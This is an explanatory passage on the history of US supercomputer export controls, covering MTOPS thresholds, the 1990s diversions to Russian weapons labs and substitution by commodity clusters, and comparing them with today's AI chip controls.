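The United States has tried to control remote use of powerful computers before. In the 1980s few companies made supercomputers, so the government could attach detailed conditions to each export. In 1987 it agreed to sell India a Cray X-MP/14 to forecast the monsoon, after India asked for a faster model. The US government feared that Indian scientists might use the machine for nuclear weapons or missiles.

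By the 1990s, US export regulations listed safeguards that officials could attach to a computer export licence. The buyer might have to supervise the computer around the clock, inspect its usage logs every day and decide who could use it. Security staff could stop a program and examine its output. Licences could also restrict access from remote terminals, for the same reason that BIS now asks who logs in to a data centre. This supervision is practical for one machine used by a few dozen scientists, but would be very expensive for a cloud company with thousands of customers.

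Officials measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a forerunner of TPP. They kept raising the threshold for the controls.

| Year | Main control level (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China |
| 2002 | 190,000 for the same group of countries |

The 1996 rules let American companies sell mid-range computers to Russian civilians without a licence, and left the companies to judge who was a civilian. In early 1997 it emerged that Silicon Graphics had sold four computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory known as Chelyabinsk-70, and that IBM machines had reached another, Arzamas-16, through a middleman. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid a fine of $8.5 million.

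Congress reacted by tightening the rules. Exporters had to notify the government before they shipped a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to such countries, and officials had to check on it afterwards. But the government raised that threshold several times over the next few years because ordinary computers were catching up. In 1999 Apple advertised a new desktop computer as a supercomputer because it was fast enough to fall under the export controls.

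Buyers could also combine cheap processors. In 1994 Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker, researchers working for NASA, linked 16 ordinary PC processors into a small supercomputer called Beowulf, and many laboratories copied the idea. India had already started a national supercomputer programme after it had trouble buying American machines, and in 1991 it unveiled PARAM, which was made of many commercially available chips. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, judged the export controls ineffective because they were based on individual computers and did not account for buyers linking many weaker ones.

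Substitution almost certainly did more than resale to erode these controls. The known diversions of 1996 and 1997 involved few machines and led to stricter rules for a time. The performance level at which controls applied rose nearly a thousandfold between 1991 and 2002 as processors improved. Secret resale may have been more common than the known cases suggest, and computer makers had a commercial reason to stress how easily foreigners could find alternatives. But no plausible amount of smuggling would have forced the government to raise the limit so that Apple could export a desktop computer.

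Today's controls should resist substitution for longer because the best AI chips come from very few factories, whereas in the 1990s several companies made suitable processors and sold them in almost every country. The November rule also counts covered companies' chips together, which avoids the mistake of judging each machine separately. It offers much less control over a data centre full of Chinese chips, which are the closest equivalent to the cheap processors that overtook the supercomputer licences.
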